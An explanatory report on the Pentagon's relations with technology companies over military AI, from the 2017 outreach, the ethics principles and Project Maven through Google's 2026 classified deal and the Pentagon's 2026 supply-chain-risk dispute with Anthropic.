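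In the fall of 2026, the office became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new name did not reflect any technical advance. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now lists only two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

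### The ethics principles

At the July 2017 meeting, McQuade said that the Board's visits often led to discussions of machines making decisions, and of what this meant for ethics and the chain of command. He wanted his subcommittee to look into it. The Board proposed a set of AI ethics principles in 2019, and the Pentagon formally adopted five in February 2020, as Lopez (2020), in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, reported:

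- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for AI.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit it.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety and effectiveness for them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and shut a system off.

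The principles were Pentagon policy, not law, so they depended on later leaders to enforce them. The deputy secretary reaffirmed them in 2021, and a 2022 plan listed 64 tasks for putting them into practice. By April 2026, 29 of these were unfinished (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division responsible for the work had filled only three of its ten positions that February. Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

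The 2020 principles had restricted the Pentagon's own use of AI. The January 2026 strategy did not mention them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The strategy's section on responsible AI promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism," Defense One (2026) reported. The strategy also directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses.

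A former senior defense official told Washington Technology that strict testing mattered more than policy language because it would keep bad software out of use. That argument is reasonable as long as the testing stays strict. The Pentagon had cut its central test oversight office by about half in May 2025, but the official said the military services did the initial testing and had more reason to care about safety.

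The principles still seem to be formally in force. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described them as the basis of the Pentagon's approach. But officials said that AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

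The Board no longer exists as a separate body. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with the much older Defense Science Board. The combined board scheduled a closed three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, for that May, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

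## Did the outreach bring technology companies and the Pentagon closer?

Mattis kept asking for closer ties with industry after the August 2017 trip. He raised the subject at an Air Force Association conference in September and again on October 9 at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army. In the October speech, he said the Pentagon had to "open the communication" with American companies "much more robustly" (Defense News, 2017).

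In a speech reported by Nextgov, Mattis promised "no favoritism, no violations of law, no violations of ethics," but said he no longer wanted "this gulf between us" to keep commercial advances from the military. His remedy was mostly organizational. The Pentagon was splitting its purchasing office in two so that research could move faster, and Mattis said that a bad process would beat good people nine times out of ten. He was probably right about the process, but slow buying and too little conversation do not explain why thousands of Google employees turned against a Pentagon project in spring 2018.

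### DIUx becomes DIU

DIUx lost its direct line to the defense secretary in February 2018, six months after Mattis had said Shah would have access to him. The office moved under the undersecretary for research and engineering, and Shah left the same month. Many people wondered that year whether the office had a future, and some asked what it had accomplished, according to Defense News' *Experiment over* (2018).

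Patrick Shanahan, Mattis's deputy, settled whether the unit would survive in August. His memo, *Redesignation of the Defense Innovation Unit* (Department of Defense, 2018), dropped "Experimental" from the name because "the organization itself is no longer an experiment." It gave the unit no new money or powers and left the new reporting line in place.

Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the security company Symantec and co-author of the study on Chinese investment, took over in September. By then the unit had awarded 81 prototype contracts, and the military was using the results of 13, according to DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Gets a New Leader* (2018). That is 16%, slightly below the one in five that Shah had expected, though some of the pilots were probably still running.

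By August 2020 the number of products in use had reached 21. In the Department of Defense's *Congratulations to the Defense Innovation Unit on your fifth Anniversary* (2020), Mark Esper, then defense secretary, said the tanker-planning tool had led to Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software operation. He also praised DIU for spreading machine-learning software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. That software put commercial AI to military use, as Mattis had wanted, but it was modest compared with the research he had heard about at Google.

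### Mattis on AI in 2018

Mattis gave his fullest public answer about AI in February 2018, when a reporter on his flight home from Europe asked whether it might change the nature of war. He had believed that weapons and tactics change but that war's basic nature, a mix of courage, fear and unpredictability, does not. He told the reporter, "I'm certainly questioning my original premise."

Mattis said "unmanned" was the wrong word for drones, because people fly them, study their video and decide whether to load bombs. He called AI "fundamentally different," although he expected that a human would still do something, even if only "open the garage door." He argued that a war would no longer serve a political purpose if people became mere spectators. He had no firm answer and was looking to the Defense Innovation Board for help, according to the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary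 Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*

In May, Mattis sent Trump a memo asking for a national AI strategy. The New York Times obtained it and reported on it that August. According to VentureBeat's (2018) summary of the story, Mattis argued that the United States was not keeping pace with China and proposed a presidential commission. He wanted the country to lead in the "transformation of the human condition" as well as in defense, borrowing the phrase from an article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. The passages that reporters described did not discuss recruiting technical talent.

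The White House had just announced a committee of officials to coordinate federal AI research, as MeriTalk pointed out, so Mattis was asking for something much broader. It is unclear whether he influenced what followed. Trump signed an order on February 11, 2019, making AI a priority for federal research, and the Pentagon released its own AI strategy the next day, according to CNAS's *The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?* (2019), but Mattis had left office by then. A national commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, also began work, but it came out of the 2018 defense act, The Washington Times (2019) reported. Congress may have wanted a commission even without Mattis's request.

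### Google leaves Project Maven

While Mattis was writing to Trump, the Pentagon was losing Google, its best-known AI partner. Google was supplying software to Project Maven, which cost about $70 million in 2017. In April 2018, about 3,100 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to stop the work.

Google replied that it had supplied only "open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer." The company said the software flagged images for a person to review, and that it would save lives and spare analysts tedious work. Gen. Steve Wilson, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, said that Maven was "not using machines in a targeting function." But a senior defense official told Defense One that the project was more than either side had admitted in public, calling it a "pathfinder" for future work between Google and the Pentagon.

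Wilson's description was accurate but incomplete. The software labeled objects in video so that analysts could narrow their search for potential targets, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. It did not choose targets or order strikes.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, held a staff meeting that month. She regretted that Google had signed the contract before it had ethical principles for such work, and said the company would take on no similar work until it had them. She also promised that Google would not build weapons, but did not define "weapons". Several employees were unimpressed. Some were surprised to learn that Google might also bid for JEDI.

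In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Less than a week later it published AI principles that allowed some military work but ruled out weapons, other technology mainly intended to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google left the JEDI competition that October, saying it could not be sure the contract would fit its principles (Wagner, 2018, *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract*). This may not have been the whole reason, since the contract involved top-secret data and Google was still seeking certifications for classified work a year later.

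### The employees' argument

American drones carried out targeted killings, and a former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues quickly connected Maven with "enabling targeted killing." On this view, engineers who make a strike easier share responsibility for it, even if their software doesn't fire the weapon and an officer gives the order. The former employee said that executives answered to shareholders, while the staff who had to build the systems felt "morally complicit."

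Unlike engineers at an arms manufacturer, who know what their company sells, Google's engineers had not taken their jobs expecting to do military work. They had built general-purpose software that Google later put to military use.

They also had little reason to believe that the work would stop at sorting video. The "pathfinder" remark suggested that the Pentagon hoped for more. Its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not define them or bar AI from any type of weapon. In August 2018 Pentagon strategists wrote that the technology behind unmanned systems could make it possible to build machines that selected and attacked targets on their own. Google would have had little say over what the military built on its work.

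Some employees extended the objection to JEDI because a military cloud would support combat at least indirectly. The objection is weaker here, since the cloud would also carry email and paperwork, but one of Mattis's priorities for it was getting information to troops in combat.

### The Pentagon's replies

Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary, called it "the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked Google to do, according to Breaking Defense (2018). Other officials argued that Maven would reduce civilian deaths by helping analysts understand the video better and make fewer mistakes about who was in it.

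Work also argued that refusing could lead to deaths. In a speech that June, he said the employees worried that their work would help to kill people, but asked, "what if it saves American lives? 500 American lives?" (The Washington Times, 2018). This is the best of the Pentagon's arguments, because it denies that engineers can avoid responsibility for deaths by refusing to take part. But it depends on how commanders would use the software. Better identification might prevent a mistaken strike, or it might make commanders confident enough to order more strikes.

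Chris Lynch, who ran a Pentagon team of technical recruits, said the military would use AI whatever Google decided. If the best engineers stayed away, he argued, "somebody who is far less capable" would build a worse product, and troops could suffer from its mistakes. He was right that Google's exit would not end the project, as more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take it over. That made it harder for the employees to claim they had prevented anything, but they could reply that they had never agreed to do the work.

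Officials also accused Google of a double standard on China. Gen. Joseph Dunford, the top U.S. military officer, said that sharing intellectual property with Chinese partners was "synonymous" with sharing it with China's military. He said he had "a hard time" with companies that did this but refused to work for the U.S. military.

In July 2019, after the investor Peter Thiel had accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" choice, Ash Carter said that a company working in China could not know whether its project was for the military. He added that Americans had a duty to their country and were "in debt to the society that we live in," as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Carter had spent years trying to win companies over, and this was a stronger claim than the ones he had made as defense secretary. If companies owe something to the society that made their success possible, they can't treat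 national defense as an optional line of business.

But a duty to the country does not determine which projects a company must accept, and an employee could recognize that duty and still think targeted killing wrong. The complaint about China also applied to companies other than Google. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* noted that Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft had research centers there too. Google had tested a censored search engine for China, but Sundar Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that it had no plans to launch one.

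Pentagon officials were more worried. In an internal memo on June 28, 2018, they admitted they had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." Joshua Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board said China could conscript its experts, whereas American experts "have to choose to work with us." He called the critics' concerns legitimate and wanted the Pentagon to offer them commitments they could verify. The Board's ethics review was part of that effort.

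The protest also led Pentagon leaders to pause their discussion of whether to tell weapons engineers more plainly that the 2012 policy did not ban autonomy. They tried to win the Board's support first.

Mattis himself said very little about the revolt at Google. In June 2018, on the eve of Trump's summit with North Korea's leader, a reporter asked whether he was talking to the company about it. He said his undersecretaries were, because they had worked on "that very contract." The reporter then asked whether he had a message for Google, but someone interrupted with another question about North Korea, and the Department of Defense transcript, *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis*, records no answer. Mattis had called for open communication with industry eight months earlier, so he missed an opportunity to make the case himself.

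### Google comes back

Google soon sought Pentagon work again. In November 2019 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, said the company was "eager to do more" with the Pentagon and was seeking the certifications it needed for classified cloud work. In Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said Google wanted to "turn the page" on Maven. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI.

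In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time news of it leaked, and around a thousand eventually signed. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

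Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use the government wants. The contract therefore offers less protection than the 2018 principles, and it covers a far more general technology than Maven's image recognition.

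The employees had less power than in 2018. Layoffs had made resignation threats less effective. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the project, which made organizing harder. Many staff did not know about the new deal because Google had not announced it to them. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so managers could argue that refusing would put the company at a disadvantage.

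### The dispute with Anthropic

By the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had what Mattis had asked for in at least one sense. It had agreements to use technology from SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon in classified settings for "lawful operational use," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt and govern AI. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reported that it replaced a Biden administration memorandum that the White House said had "burdened American AI adoption."

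Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to allow their use for all lawful purposes. Its talks with the Pentagon collapsed early in the year. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often applies that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

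The Pentagon and the company disagreed over who decides how the military uses a commercial model. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. The argument for the company's position is that the law may lag behind the technology. For example, a lawful-use clause would let agencies use AI to analyze personal data bought from brokers, a practice that legal experts told Nolan is lawful but could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

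OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits but signed its own deal soon afterward. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Pressure from staff and customers could evidently still affect a contract's terms, even if it no longer prevented the contract.

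The administration was partly divided over Anthropic. Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on September 3 despite comments from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Later that month a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In a separate case, another judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally against the company over its criticism of how the military might use AI, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).
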